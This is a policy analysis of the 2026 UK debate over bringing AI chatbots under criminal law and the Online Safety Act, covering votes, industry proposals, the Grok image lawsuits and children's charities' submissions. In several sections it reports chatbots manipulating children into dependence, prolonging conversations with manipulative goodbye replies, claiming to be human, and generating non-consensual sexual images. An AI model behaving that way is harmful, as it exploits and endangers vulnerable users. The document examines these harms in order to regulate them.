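Clement-Jones wanted four assurances before his party would consider supporting the government's clause. He asked the government to promise that its regulations would remove the need to prove human intent for AI-generated content, and that ministers would not use the power to change the rules for services that are not AI. He also asked for a stronger form of parliamentary scrutiny for major decisions and a duty on companies to share their technical blueprints with Ofcom. Without all four, he said, the clause was "a dangerous blank cheque".

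Ministers can probably use section 216A to solve the problem of intent, because it lets them change the Act's definitions, but Hanson did not promise in his April speeches that they would. The Kidron amendments solved the problem only for content harmful to children, which does not have to amount to an offence, so intent does not matter. For adults, Kidron relied on the Act's existing definition of illegal content, so much the same difficulty remained.

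### One case under both proposals

A single case makes the differences easier to see. Suppose a 14-year-old uses a companion app that has no search function and no way to share content. Over several weeks, the chatbot makes the child dependent on it and then encourages the child to self-harm.

The government's power has no effect until ministers make regulations. If those regulations apply the illegal content duties to the app, the company must assess the risk of illegal content and take steps to prevent it. Ofcom can fine the company heavily if it fails, even if it is based in California. Someone must still decide whether the chatbot's messages are illegal, and unless ministers have also dealt with intent, the company can argue that nobody meant to encourage self-harm. The weeks of emotional manipulation are not illegal content, so to address them the government would need to use section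 214A, its separate power over children's access to internet services. The parents can report what happened to Ofcom, but Ofcom does not have to resolve their complaint.

Under the Kidron amendments, the messages are covered because they are harmful to a child, regardless of intent. The manipulation may also be covered, as exploitative design. Supplying the chatbot is an offence, so the police can investigate the company. The company's best defence is to prove that it assessed the risk in writing, took other reasonable steps and gave users a way to report harmful content. A director who knew about the problem and let it continue could go to prison. If the danger is serious and imminent, the family can ask a court for an order before any trial.

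If the company is in California, police in England may find it very hard to prosecute. Kidron's provision on blocking does not apply, because the app is outside the Online Safety Act.

The Kidron amendments therefore described the harm to the child much better and gave the family a way to act on it. The government's approach was more likely to work against a foreign company, but only after ministers had written the rules. In principle, Parliament could have combined a regulatory duty for all providers with a small number of offences for the worst conduct, and for about four weeks the bill contained both. Hanson rejected the combination as an "overlapping and duplicative" criminal regime.

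### How the parties and the campaigners lined up

The recorded votes on the subject were these:

| Date (2026) | House | Question | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 March | Lords | Add Kidron's duty to assess the risk of AI child abuse images | 121 | 145 |
| 18 March | Lords | Add Kidron's offence on chatbots and terrorism | 203 | 148 |
| 18 March | Lords | Add the government's power | 83 | 64 |
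| 14 April | Commons | Accept 502 Lords amendments together, including the government's power | 247 | 21 |
| 16 April | Lords | Insist on the Kidron amendments | 115 | 121 |

Before the vote on 18 March, campaigners issued a joint statement, dated 10 March, with 31 signatories. On the day of the vote, Kidron told peers that 45 expert organisations supported her amendments and that she believed they had written to every member of the House. The two figures may come from different letters, so 14 more organisations did not necessarily join between the two dates.

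The Liberal Democrats were the most united party. All 46 of their peers who voted on 18 March supported Kidron. Clement-Jones wanted duties in the Act itself and said that safety by design should be "the price of entry into the UK market".

The Conservatives had no single position. Kidron said she believed they had a free vote, meaning their whips did not tell them how to vote. UK Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill* (2026) lists 79 Conservatives who supported her and two who opposed her. Lord Davies of Gower, who spoke for the party on the bill, is not listed on either side. Kidron told him in her closing speech that the choice was "a binary", so he had perhaps hoped for something in between.

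Crossbenchers backed her by 45 to one. Nine bishops, including the Archbishop of Canterbury, also supported her, as did both Green peers who voted. Labour provided 142 of the 148 votes against, and three Labour peers rebelled.

These figures overstate how far peers agreed on what the law should be. Kidron was speaking for a set of amendments, and many of the speeches were about children, but the recorded vote was on the terrorism clause. She also asked peers to tell the government that if ministers could not accept her version, they should "come back with something" better, so a peer could vote with her without wanting every line of her text to become law.

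Later that evening, the Lords also voted to add the government's power, with fewer than half as many peers taking part as in the earlier vote. Kidron and Clement-Jones voted against it, as did Lord Davies and 36 other Conservatives, according to UK Parliament. Lord Davies had not voted for Kidron's proposal either.

### The end of the offences

The House of Commons Library (2026) counts the chatbot offences among 27 changes, out of 532, that the Lords had made against the government's wishes. The Commons considered all of them on 14 April. Parallel Parliament records that it rejected the Kidron amendments without a separate vote, so no list shows which MPs supported them. Just before, MPs had voted 277 to 158 to reject an amendment about banning organisations linked to Iran, so the opposition could evidently gather a large vote that evening. Since there was no such vote on chatbots, Dinenage's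 speech is better evidence of her own opinion than of her party's priorities.

The vote of 247 to 21 is even less informative, because it accepted 502 amendments at once, on subjects ranging from protests to child cruelty. An MP could have opposed them for reasons unrelated to AI.

Instead of creating the offences, the government offered to report to Parliament by the end of the year. Kidron told the Lords on 16 April that ministers had agreed to meet her only after making this offer, which she called a sign of "process not action" (Parallel Parliament). Clement-Jones said a progress report would "protect absolutely no one today" (Parallel Parliament). Baroness Butler-Sloss, a crossbencher, thought the government was well meaning, though "strong on discussion but weak on action".

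Hanson replied that everyone agreed on the aim and disagreed only about the method. He argued that criminal offences were disproportionate, could catch people acting in good faith, and would not focus on the most culpable. Kidron pressed for one more chance to ask the Commons to reconsider.

She lost by 121 votes to 115, largely because many of her earlier supporters were absent. Her side had 88 fewer votes than in March, including 33 fewer Conservatives and 22 fewer crossbenchers. Hardly any of the missing peers had changed sides, and no Conservative voted against her.

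Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill* (2026) shows that 123 Conservatives voted on Iran at 15:43 that day, but only 45 voted on chatbots in the Lords at 16:07. (The list of names in UK Parliament has 46, and one fewer Labour rebel.) Between the two votes, Labour's vote against the opposition fell only from 130 to 117. It was a Thursday afternoon, and Kidron had cut her speech short to reach the vote sooner, while her supporters had agreed not to speak. Some Conservatives may have gone home and others may have abstained on purpose, but Hansard does not record why anyone was absent. Seven more Conservative votes for the offences would have sent them back to the Commons, where the government's majority could have rejected them again.

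That ended the dispute over chatbots in this bill. The two Houses kept exchanging amendments on other subjects, such as fly-tipping and Iran, until late April. The Commons votes of 20 April (292 to 158; TheyWorkForYou, *House of Commons*, 2026) and 27 April (253 to 143; UK Parliament, *Find House of Commons votes*) were both about Iran. The bill became law on 29 April without the Kidron amendments.

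Some accounts could mislead readers about the status of the offences. The day after the March vote, Figueiredo (2026) correctly reported that the Commons might overturn the result, but the headline, *Creation of criminal offense for unsafe AI chatbots gets UK lawmakers' backing*, could on its own suggest that Parliament had decided. A note by the law firm RPC, *Legislative proposal to criminalise unsafe AI chatbots* (2026), is more misleading. It came out on 11 June, eight weeks after the Lords had dropped the offences, and still described them as a proposal on its way to the Commons. Companies reading it could have prepared for criminal penalties that were no longer before Parliament.

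The surviving provision requires ministers to report to Parliament by 31 December 2026 on progress towards regulations under section 216A. Hanson called this a "clear and concrete demonstration" of the government's intention to close the gap. The duty does not commit ministers to making regulations or to a date for them, and they could meet it by reporting that they were still considering the matter.

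## What AI companies and their trade body said and did

The House of Lords dropped the criminal offences in April, leaving ministers to set chatbot companies' duties through regulations. The consultation was still open, and companies had good reason to use it to argue about which products the rules should cover. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and the UK technology trade association techUK also published their own proposals in May.

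### Which companies took part

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) lists the organisations that responded to the consultation in an annex to its *Summary of evidence document* (2026). They include OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Microsoft, Meta, Snap, X and xAI, along with techUK. Character.AI and Replika, two well-known companion chatbot services, are not on the list.

The annex does not record any of these companies' views. Respondents to the full questionnaire chose which chapters to answer, so a company could respond without mentioning chatbots. Character.AI and Replika may have let a trade body argue for them, or ignored the matter.

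MPs questioned some of the same companies that spring. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026) records a hearing on 24 March with witnesses from X, TikTok, Meta and Google, which followed up an inquiry into social media, misinformation and harmful algorithms. Beyond the Vote's *Committee oral evidence* (2026) covers the Education Committee's session on 28 April, where Snapchat's head of platform safety appeared. These records show that Google, Meta, Microsoft, Anthropic and Snap took part in the wider debate, but not whether they supported or opposed the February plan.

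Elon Musk, who controls xAI, has called the existing law, the Online Safety Act, one of the strictest regimes in the world and a threat to free speech, according to The Next Web's *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok*. He probably would not welcome the February plan to extend the Act, but this is a guess, and xAI's own submission to the consultation may have been more measured.

In *The UK Online Safety Act*, a page last updated on 29 July 2026, OpenAI says it is "committed to complying" with the Act. It describes the automated systems it uses to find illegal and harmful material, including hash-matching, which compares files with known illegal images. The only product it discusses separately is ChatGPT Search, where it says it acts to protect users from such material in search results. This fits Ofcom's view of what the Act already covers. OpenAI does not say whether the Act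 applies, or should apply, to what ChatGPT writes without searching. The company is therefore promising to obey a law that already binds it, which is little evidence of whether it wants the law extended.

The same page offers UK users a form for complaining that OpenAI has broken the Act. OpenAI aims to review complaints within 10 business days, but replies only if it needs more information or has some to share. The form partly addresses Baroness Kidron's criticism that families had nowhere to turn, although OpenAI itself decides how to handle the complaints.

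### OpenAI's proposals for Europe and the UK

OpenAI's *A European youth safety blueprint for AI chatbots*, published in May 2026, addresses both the European Union and the UK. OpenAI starts from the view that young people should have access to AI and that this access should be seen as a right. It describes AI as a tool for learning and making things, unlike social media, which it says was designed to capture attention. It therefore concludes that regulators should keep a clear distinction between AI tools and other digital services.

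This contrast is too simple, because the consultation asked about flattering language and features that prompt users to keep talking, which also capture attention. OpenAI accepts this later in the document, where it says AI systems should not intentionally encourage compulsive use or emotional overreliance.

In fact, the blueprint asks governments to impose quite a lot on chatbot companies. They would have to:

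- estimate which users are under 18, and apply the more protective settings whenever they are unsure
- build in measures against content that is unsafe for children, such as graphic sexual or violent material
- make clear to teenagers that they are talking to a machine, and guard against design that could mislead them into seeing it as a romantic partner or a personal companion
- offer break reminders and direct a distressed user to a helpline, where the risk justifies it
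- give parents controls that are easy to find, and by default tell a parent with a linked account if a teenager expresses suicidal intent

Much of this resembles the Kidron amendments, but Kidron wanted to punish exploitative design whether or not the company intended the effect. In its discussion of the problem, OpenAI objects to systems that companies "intentionally" build to encourage dependence. Its formal recommendation omits that word but refers to manipulative design "targeting minors". Either wording could exempt a company that designed its chatbot to please all users and then found that lonely teenagers became attached to it.

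OpenAI does not propose keeping children out of chatbots altogether. Its parental controls would let a parent link to the account of a teenager over 13, block use at set hours, and switch off the chatbot's memory of earlier conversations. The controls leave much of the work to parents and only work if the teenager uses the linked account. People can also use ChatGPT without logging in. OpenAI says these users get the more protective version by default, but a parent could not set hours or receive alerts for a child whose account the company cannot identify.

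### techUK's case for narrower rules

The trade association techUK accepted in *Children Online* (14 May 2026) that it was "in principle, reasonable" to extend the Act's duties to chatbots it did not cover. It also said that concerns about chatbots, including emotional dependence, were real. It disagreed with the government's critics about how far the new duties should go.

techUK wanted the government to confine them to companion services and expressly exclude AI features embedded in other kinds of product. It compared a chatbot that simulates emotional intimacy with an AI tutor inside a school platform. If the law treats them alike, techUK argued, it will burden a useful product and may give too little attention to the dangerous one. As a model for tutoring tools it pointed to the Department for Education's product standards, which rule out manipulative design and making the software seem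 human.

The association also opposed bans on particular features. It said the same feature can be harmless on one service and risky on another, depending on the default settings, the moderation and the company's business model. It preferred a risk assessment of each service, overseen by Ofcom. Its examples came from social media, but the argument also applies to chatbots. A ban on memory would stop a companion app from using past conversations to make a child feel that nobody else understands them, but it would also stop a tutor from returning to the fractions a pupil got wrong last week.

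This is a good argument against crude bans but a weaker one against the government's method. techUK complained that bans "in primary legislation" could not make such distinctions, but regulations under sections 216A and 214A can, and ministers can revise them without a new Act.

Assessment led by Ofcom also depends on Ofcom being effective. techUK described the Act as "already working to protect children online", a much more favourable view than the Molly Rose Foundation had given in February. Unless the regulator checks them closely, assessments that companies write about their own products are also open to the Children's Commissioner's complaint about marking one's own homework.

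techUK did not reject firm rules altogether. It saw a reasonable case for tougher requirements on clearly high-risk functions, such as direct messaging with strangers, and said that a platform whose design is fundamentally oriented around keeping children online for very long periods warrants "some kind of intervention". That second concession could matter a great deal for companion chatbots, since a company that earns money from long conversations has an obvious reason to prolong them.

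On age checks, techUK wanted the strength of the check to match the risk. It said that requiring an identity document was proportionate for viewing explicit material but not for reading a content feed. It cited early data from Australia showing that a substantial proportion of under-16s still had access to social media after a ban. It also opposed age limits on VPNs and wanted a national approach that would let one age check work across several services, so that people did not have to hand over personal data repeatedly.

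Matching age checks to risk is fairly easy when each product does one thing, but a general chatbot may help with homework and also take part in sexual role-play, if its maker allows that. The company could check every user's age, which techUK would probably consider excessive for a homework tool, or check only people who ask for the riskier functions. OpenAI's approach is to estimate users' ages in the background and change what the chatbot will do accordingly.

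### Where a general chatbot would fall

techUK's proposal to regulate companions and leave out tools has the same difficulty. techUK offered three questions for deciding which services the new duties should cover: whether the service encourages strong emotional attachment, whether it personalises its behaviour in ways that deepen dependence, and whether children use it in a setting where they are already vulnerable. These are sensible questions, but the answers do not always match the product's label.

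| Product | If the law goes by the label | If the law goes by techUK's questions |
|---|---|---|
| Companion app | Covered | Covered, because its purpose is attachment |
| AI tutor in a school platform | Not covered | Probably not covered, unless it builds a personal bond |
| General chatbot with a memory | Not covered | Possibly covered, if it adapts to a child who comes to depend on it |
| Chatbot inside a messaging app | Not covered, as an embedded feature | Possibly covered, for the same reason |

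techUK seems to want both approaches at once. Earlier in the same paper it says that a service's features should decide whether rules apply to it, and that "platform labels" should not. It warns that definitions written category by category will soon be out of date. "Companion service" is a category of just that kind, and a company could try to escape it by describing its product as an assistant.

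techUK's own evidence points the same way. It cites research by Internet Matters in which 64% of children aged 9 to 17 used AI chatbots, and some said they turned to them because they had nobody else to talk to. That finding is about chatbots in general. In November Ofcom likewise reported that both children and adults were turning to chatbots for companionship. The regulator published Ofcom's *Artificial Intimacy* (2026), a discussion paper on AI companions and online safety, on the same day. If people find companionship in general chatbots, a rule limited to products that companies sell as companions will miss some of the relationships it is meant to deal with.

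Kidron's much wider definition of a companion chatbot would have avoided this, but it might have covered almost every conversational product. A better rule would probably base each duty on what a chatbot can do. Rules on romantic role-play would then apply to a general chatbot that offers it, but not to a school tutor that can't. techUK's three questions could help the government write such a rule, provided it dropped the blanket exclusion for embedded features.

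techUK's case for confining new duties to companion chatbots was about children's safety and emotional dependence. But the government's firm promise in February covered illegal content from all chatbots, and the images that led to it came from a general chatbot. If ministers also applied techUK's narrow scope to illegal content, they could leave open the gap that Ofcom had found with the separate Grok service.

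In a joint statement published by Check My Ads, signatories including the NSPCC, the Molly Rose Foundation and 5Rights object that even the government's plan brings chatbots only partly into the Act, on the basis of their content. They say chatbots should be regulated as harmful products instead.

### What the industry told the government

Officials read each of the 279 individual emails sent to the consultation, many of them from businesses and civil society groups. DSIT summarised the arguments by theme without saying which company had made which, and sometimes included a point that only one respondent had raised. The summary therefore shows what the industry argued but not how many companies agreed.

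Businesses and charities agreed about the risks more than their public statements suggest. Both raised concerns about chatbots that imitate empathy, friendship or romance, and both wanted regulation to focus on high-risk functions, including simulated emotion, romantic or sexual role-play, features that prolong use, and persistent memory. These functions are not limited to companion apps, since general chatbots can have persistent memory too. Both groups also supported limits on what chatbots say to children about sensitive subjects, and clear reminders that the user is talking to AI.

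Respondents disagreed over minimum ages. DSIT says a wide range of "non-industry" respondents supported them, some wanting to stop under-16s using chatbots and others wanting to stop under-18s using companion chatbots. Civil society groups also asked the government to bring chatbots comprehensively into the Act. Industry respondents preferred a risk-based framework, which they said would give businesses certainty and still protect children as the technology changed.

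Industry respondents mainly warned DSIT that a broad legal definition of a chatbot, or blanket rules for every type, could discourage companies from developing and testing new chatbots. They were also concerned that restrictions on common communication features in games could make some products less viable in the UK.

The worry about definitions has a basis in section 216A, whose breadth Kidron had also criticised. The industry's prediction about innovation is harder to assess, because DSIT's summary gives no costs and no example of a chatbot that a company would abandon. When the questionnaire asked about the effects of age limits, "few" respondents, which the summary defines as 6% to 10% of responses, mentioned the burden on business.

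### How the companies changed their products

Several of the best-known safety changes came before 16 February, so the February plan cannot have caused them. In most cases the pressure came from the United States.

OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025. A month earlier, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had taken his own life, had sued the company. A press report from February, reproduced in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *UK govt plans to extend online safety rules to AI chatbots*, connects the controls with his death. It says OpenAI was also rolling out age prediction, software that judges whether an account probably belongs to someone under 18 so that ChatGPT can apply extra safeguards. OpenAI's UK page confirms that the company was using age prediction by late July. In May it had not yet reached the EU.

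Neither the UK page nor the blueprint gives an error rate for the software. If the software classifies an adult as a teenager, the adult loses some features but can appeal. A teenager classified as an adult loses the protection and has little reason to complain. OpenAI says it applies the protective settings when it is unsure of a user's age, which should reduce the number of teenagers treated as adults. An outside test would need to measure how often the software is confident about a user's age but wrong.

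OpenAI was also under pressure from European regulators. On 31 August 2026 ChatGPT became the first AI chatbot to fall under the stricter tier of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the company had until the end of November to comply. In the middle of that month OpenAI released a tool for detecting child sexual abuse material, along with guidance for developers and support for police investigators. OpenAI's *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse* described these as a continuation of its existing work on child safety. The measures address the illegal content that worried the UK government, but their timing alone does not show that they were a response to any one government.

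Character.AI went further than OpenAI. In October 2025 it announced that by 25 November it would stop under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its characters. Teenagers could still use other parts of the service, such as its video and story tools, so Kidron's remark that the service had closed to under-18s was a slight simplification. By then Megan Garcia had been suing the company in the United States for a year over her son's death. *It's Time for Accountability* (2026), from the US policy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, describes Character.AI as being at the centre of claims that its products contributed to several teenage suicides.

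An outside check in November 2026 found a different weakness. Phillips, in *The Ticker Tape*, asked characters on the service whether they were human, and two said yes, one while playing Oscar Wilde. Those answers would break the disclosure rule that OpenAI proposes for teenagers, although the characters are meant to stay in role and an adult may well understand that. The answers do not show whether the age restriction stops a 15-year-old from starting a conversation.

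Meta announced in January 2026 that it would suspend teenagers' access to AI characters across its apps while it prepared a new version with parental controls. Teenagers kept access to Meta AI, its general assistant. The company had been under scrutiny in the United States since August 2025, when Reuters revealed internal guidelines that had allowed its chatbots to have romantic conversations with children. Meta identifies teenagers by the birthday they give and by its own age prediction, so the suspension's effectiveness depends on the accuracy of those methods. The suspension makes the same distinction between characters and general assistants that techUK later proposed, and it does not address teenagers who treat the assistant as a friend.

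British pressure played a more visible part at xAI. The company launched Grok's image feature in December 2025, and Computer Weekly's *Lucie Audibert, solicitor in MP Jess Asato's Grok case* gives an estimate of three million sexualised images in the 11 days before xAI restricted the feature to paying users. Robinson (2026) points out in *Oregon and Virginia sue SpaceX over what Grok's makers said about safety* that the estimate comes from a sample and does not take into account whether the people shown had consented. Charging for the feature reduced the number of people who could make such images, but did not in itself change what paying users could make.

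On 15 January, three days after Ofcom opened its investigation, X announced limits on intimate images. The Next Web reports that Apple had also privately threatened to remove Grok from its App Store, and that prosecutors in Paris opened an inquiry into sexual imagery of children linked to the tool. In early February, Reuters found that Grok was still generating sexualised images of people even when users said that the subjects did not consent.

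On 23 November the attorneys general of Oregon and Virginia announced consumer protection lawsuits against Musk's companies. The states allege that the companies told users their products were safe and their safeguards effective while Grok was producing sexualised images of children and of adults who had not consented. According to Robinson, Virginia relies entirely on misrepresentation and concealment, while Oregon also challenges the product's design. If the states win on misrepresentation, a company's public assurances about safety could expose it to as much legal risk as the product itself.

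### Jess Asato's case against xAI

The British lawsuit is about design and personal data. Jess Asato, the Labour MP for Lowestoft, had spent 18 months campaigning against "nudification" apps, which use AI to undress people in photographs. After she publicly criticised Grok in January, users prompted it to make images of her in a bikini and a video in which men appear to prepare her for a sexual assault. She says X repeatedly rejected complaints about the material and removed it only after a lawyer intervened (Tech Times UK, *MP Who Campaigned Against AI Porn Says Grok Generated Sexualised Images*, 2026).

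She filed a claim against xAI at the High Court on 3 June for misuse of private information and breaches of data protection law. *Who answers for AI*, a commentary by the law firm Slaughter and May, says the claim is believed to be the first of its kind in English law and that others may follow. On 28 July she asked for an order requiring xAI to delete every copy of the images and take "effective and permanent technical measures" to prevent Grok from making more. The order would also stop xAI from using her data to train its systems. She is also seeking damages.

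xAI could argue that the people who typed the requests are to blame. Asato's lawyers have tried to meet that argument in two ways. They allege that Grok sometimes added sexual details that nobody had asked for, and they cite internal instructions that allegedly told the chatbot to "assume good intent" and that there were no restrictions on adult sexual content. The instructions also told it to refuse help with crime, by The Next Web's account of the claim, so they may help xAI as well. If the court accepts the allegations, it would have grounds to treat the images as a result of how the company built Grok, and would not need to find that anyone at xAI wanted a picture of Asato in particular.

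In July, Musk's AI business did not respond to requests for comment on the claim and had not yet filed a defence. By 20 November it had filed one, and the company, by then called SpaceXSI, denies liability, according to the headline of Claims Journal's *Musk's SpaceXSI Denies Liability in UK Lawmaker's Over Grok Images Suit* (2026). No court has ruled on the allegations.

Asato also wants chatbots to come under the Online Safety Act, but her lawsuit does not depend on that change. Data protection law, which Rei-Anderson had suggested using, may cover the privately made pictures that Ofcom could not investigate. Slaughter and May thinks the case raises fundamental questions about whether developers are liable for what their products generate.

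The order itself would protect only her. To obey it, xAI would need either to recognise her reliably in any photograph a user uploads or to build a safeguard that covers everybody, and the second may well be simpler. A victory would do much less for a child who has become dependent on a companion chatbot, because that child's complaint is about the relationship. There may be no image or misuse of personal data for a court to stop.

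## What children's organisations asked for in the consultation

Children's organisations wrote at length about dependence on chatbots in their submissions to the government's consultation. They had almost three months to prepare and specific questions to answer, so the submissions are much better evidence of their settled policies than their quotes from the first week.

The organisations agreed that companies should deal with the risks before children use a chatbot, but disagreed about which children, if any, should have access in the meantime.

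### What each organisation proposed

Dame Rachel de Souza, the Children's Commissioner for England, made the strictest proposal. She wanted companies to keep everyone under 18 off any chatbot until they had proved that it was safe and good for children's wellbeing. She wrote that she had "resisted calls for bans until now" and described age limits for online services as an emergency measure that would end once a company had removed the risky features or dealt with the harm. When she was asked which of twelve chatbot features were riskiest, she said that all of them were risky. She also said that children should not turn to AI for emotional support "under any circumstances", which seems to rule out even a product carefully tested for that use.

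She asked for new legislation to bring every AI product under both online safety law and product safety standards. She demanded that AI companies prove their products are safe for children before releasing them to "the UK market or UK-based child users". Read literally, this could also keep a chatbot from adults, though she probably did not intend that, since the rest of her submission is about children.

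5Rights wanted to ban chatbots for children under 13, saying they are less able to recognise how a personalised service influences them. For those aged 13 to 18, it proposed that independent assessors certify each chatbot against standards for different age bands before teenagers could use it, and again after any significant change. Companies update their chatbots often, so the number of repeat checks would depend on what counts as significant. 5Rights also proposed a "circuit breaker" that would let the government pause a release when there was little evidence of safety and the possible harm was serious.

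The Molly Rose Foundation supported restrictions on high-risk features, including chatbots. It rejected a social media ban for under-16s and proposed an enforced minimum age of 13 for social media, messaging and high-risk gaming services. Companies that wanted to serve young people would have to build versions that were safe by design. The foundation asked for quick legislation to remove barriers to enforcement, followed by a new Online Safety Act with a general duty of care.

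The IWF (2026) chose the consultation's option of a minimum age combined with limits on features. It did not name an age, but wanted an independent body to set age thresholds, as the British Board of Film Classification does for films. The IWF and other organisations that work against child sexual abuse also called for a legal requirement to test chatbots, and for ministers to use section 216A to bring all chatbots under the Online Safety Act. Chatbots would have to refer people who asked about abuse images to a suitable service, such as Stop It Now, a helpline for anyone worried about their own or another person's behaviour.

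| Organisation | Age limit for chatbots | Features of most concern | Before children use a chatbot | Who enforces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Children's Commissioner | 18, until the company proves it safe | All twelve on the government's list | Company proves safety and benefit to wellbeing | Ofcom, using independent age-rating criteria |
| 5Rights | 13 | Memory, flattery and simulated empathy in combination | Independent certification for ages 13 to 18 | Ofcom and the Information Commissioner's Office, with an expert panel |
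| Molly Rose Foundation | Restrictions on chatbots as a high-risk feature | Flattery and prompts to keep talking | Company builds a version that is safe by design | A regulator with stronger powers under a new Act |
| IWF | A minimum age, set independently | Sexual role-play, simulated abuse, image generation | Product testing and risk assessment | Ofcom |

In their submissions, 5Rights and the Molly Rose Foundation drew on *Me, Myself and AI*, Internet Matters' 2025 report on children and chatbots, and the IWF recommended the NSPCC's proposals for preventing grooming in private messages.

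### How a chatbot could make a child dependent

5Rights and the Molly Rose Foundation gave the fullest accounts of how a chatbot might harm a child without producing anything illegal. An invented example shows how this could happen step by step.

A lonely 13-year-old starts by asking a chatbot for help with homework. It answers immediately at any hour, in fluent and confident language, and the child begins to trust it. Children are more likely than adults to see a chatbot as almost human, so the child tells it about a quarrel with a friend. The chatbot replies with apparent sympathy and takes the child's side. Because it stores earlier conversations, it can bring up the quarrel the next day and adapt its replies to what the child seems to like or fear. It also asks questions that always give the child a reason to continue. Unlike a human friend, it is never busy, bored or critical, and the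 child gradually takes fewer problems to other people.

The danger is greatest if the child then becomes suicidal, and by that stage the adults who could help may know nothing about it. The foundation warned that a chatbot that tends to agree can reinforce suicidal thoughts that it should challenge, and it shared Samaritans' concern about safeguards in long conversations.

5Rights emphasised that these features do more harm together than separately. A child may shrug off a single compliment, but flattery combined with memory and simulated empathy can persuade the child that the chatbot understands them. 5Rights also thought this trust would make children less likely to check false information. De Souza was more concerned that AI would crowd out human relationships at the age when they do most to shape a child.

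The evidence for these steps is uneven. The foundation cited experiments with 3,300 American adults, in which manipulative replies to a user's goodbye increased engagement after the goodbye by up to fourteen times. This is good evidence that a chatbot can prolong a conversation, but the participants were adults, and a long conversation is not the same as dependence. On dependence, the foundation cited a study of Reddit posts in which teenagers described poor sleep, trouble at school and strained relationships. Teenagers who post about such problems are probably not typical of those who use chatbots. Loneliness may also lead children to use chatbots, so heavy use by lonely children does not show that the chatbot isolated them.

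The foundation argued that gaps in the research should not delay action, because companies' conduct showed that they wanted to maximise the time people spent on their products. Most of its examples came from social media, but it also cited a New York Times report on OpenAI, saying the company had told designers in November 2025 to increase daily users by 5% by the end of the year. Such a target gives a company a reason to keep features that bring users back, though it does not prove that OpenAI wanted to make children dependent.

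### Abuse images and sexual role-play

The IWF was concerned about a different harm, which often involves illegal material. An image generator learns patterns from a very large number of pictures and uses those patterns to make new images or alter existing ones. If its safeguards fail, an offender can use it to produce abuse images without meeting a child. When the offender starts from an ordinary photograph, the victim is a real child who may not know the image exists.

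In a Commons speech reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 19th March 2026* (2026), an MP said that the IWF had found 13 AI-generated videos of child sexual abuse in 2024 and 3,440 in 2025. Nearly two thirds of the 2025 videos were in the most severe legal category. These figures cover AI tools in general, so they do not show how many videos came from chatbots.

The IWF's evidence about chatbots was more limited. Over two months in 2025, its analysts acted on 17 reports of AI-generated abuse images on one website where users choose a character to talk to. Some of the images were in the gallery of characters and others behind the chat window. The law did not allow the IWF to test whether the chatbots had generated them. The case therefore proves only that the site was displaying illegal images, which its operator could have removed. To stop a chatbot generating such images, a company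 would have to block the request or check each picture before the user sees it.

The IWF also found companion chatbots that posed as children and encouraged users to act out abuse, and it feared they would make such behaviour seem normal. When children use sexualised companions, the conversation can resemble grooming, with the chatbot flattering the child, treating them as unusually mature and then moving on to sex. A child who gets used to this may find it harder to recognise the same approach from an adult. One of the IWF's examples was a 2024 press test in which a Character.AI chatbot behaved this way towards a tester posing as a 15-year-old. The company has since restricted its service for under-18s.

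The IWF, however, gave higher priority to three technical measures than to chatbots: safeguards in encrypted messaging, warnings aimed at potential offenders, and software on children's devices that blocks nude images. In the joint recommendations, the organisations estimated that regulating chatbots would make a "partial" contribution to reducing grooming and sexual extortion, and a "limited" one to reducing the circulation of known abuse images.

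### Age limits or safer design

De Souza's best argument is that, while the evidence is incomplete, companies should have to show that their chatbots are safe, rather than leaving children to show that they are unsafe. Chatbots have no standard safety test. An age limit would also put pressure on companies, because they would lose their young users until they changed the product. She admitted that what she had heard from children about chatbots was "limited anecdotal evidence", but she believed the government had waited too long with social media and was about to repeat the mistake.

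5Rights argued that an age limit above 13 would draw attention away from how a service works. It made this case mainly about social media, then applied much of it to chatbots. A child who gets past an age check finds the same manipulative features, while the parents believe the child is safe. A limit of 16 also does nothing for a 17-year-old, and the company may treat the age check as the end of its responsibility.

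De Souza's proposal avoids some of these objections because her limit would cover everyone under 18, and a company could lift it only by making the product safer. She could also argue that waiting for the regulator, Ofcom, to try again at safer design would leave children exposed to the same risks. The Online Safety Act was supposed to make services safe by design, but by her account Ofcom identified risky features such as livestreaming and then left the corresponding safety measures out of its codes for companies.

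De Souza's and 5Rights' positions on chatbots are closer than they appear, since both would keep a 15-year-old away from a chatbot that had not passed an assessment. They differ more over younger children. If a company built a maths tutor that passed every test, De Souza would let a 10-year-old use it, but 5Rights would make the child wait until 13. Although 5Rights warned against relying on age limits, its own limit would apply however well a chatbot was designed.

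The Molly Rose Foundation doubted that a social media ban would last. Like techUK, it pointed to the under-16s in Australia who still had access. It also cited research from the University of Chicago suggesting that compliance would fall over time because teenagers who obey the ban lose out socially. This argument is weaker for chatbots, because a teenager who stops using one doesn't usually lose touch with friends, as one who leaves Instagram may. But a teenager who is already attached to a companion chatbot may try very hard to get it back.

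De Souza and the IWF's joint recommendations accepted that age limits could push children towards less regulated services. A child who cannot open ChatGPT might find a small foreign companion app with no age check and few safeguards. De Souza asked for the same rules to apply to every service with comparable risks, and for app stores, device makers and internet providers to check ages too. That would make unsafe apps harder to reach, but children can reach a chatbot on a website without an app store, and Ofcom would still have to find that chatbot.

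Strict rules on age or design for the best-known chatbots could make the worst ones more attractive. If an approved chatbot stops flattering teenagers and encourages them to log off, some will prefer one that still flatters them and lets them stay on.

De Souza, the foundation and the IWF disagreed about age limits, but all warned that children might not tell an adult about harm on a service they were not supposed to use. De Souza suggested giving parents advice on handling these conversations. The risk may be greater with a companion chatbot than with social media, because no other user is there to notice that something is wrong.

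### Which harms and which chatbots the rules should cover

In its February plan, the government promised action on illegal content, which suited the IWF better than it suited the other organisations. The IWF and its partners still wanted the government to go further and deal with chatbots that "simulate the offence of sexual communication with a child". The offence applies to an adult who communicates with a child, so a chatbot that writes the same messages may not commit it. Peers had identified a similar difficulty with the offence of encouraging self-harm.

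The Molly Rose Foundation thought Parliament was right to begin with the most urgent dangers, such as illegal content, but said the Act was badly suited to what it called chronic harms, including compulsive use and damaged relationships. These harms build up over many conversations that may each be harmless, so a company cannot remove them as it would an illegal picture.

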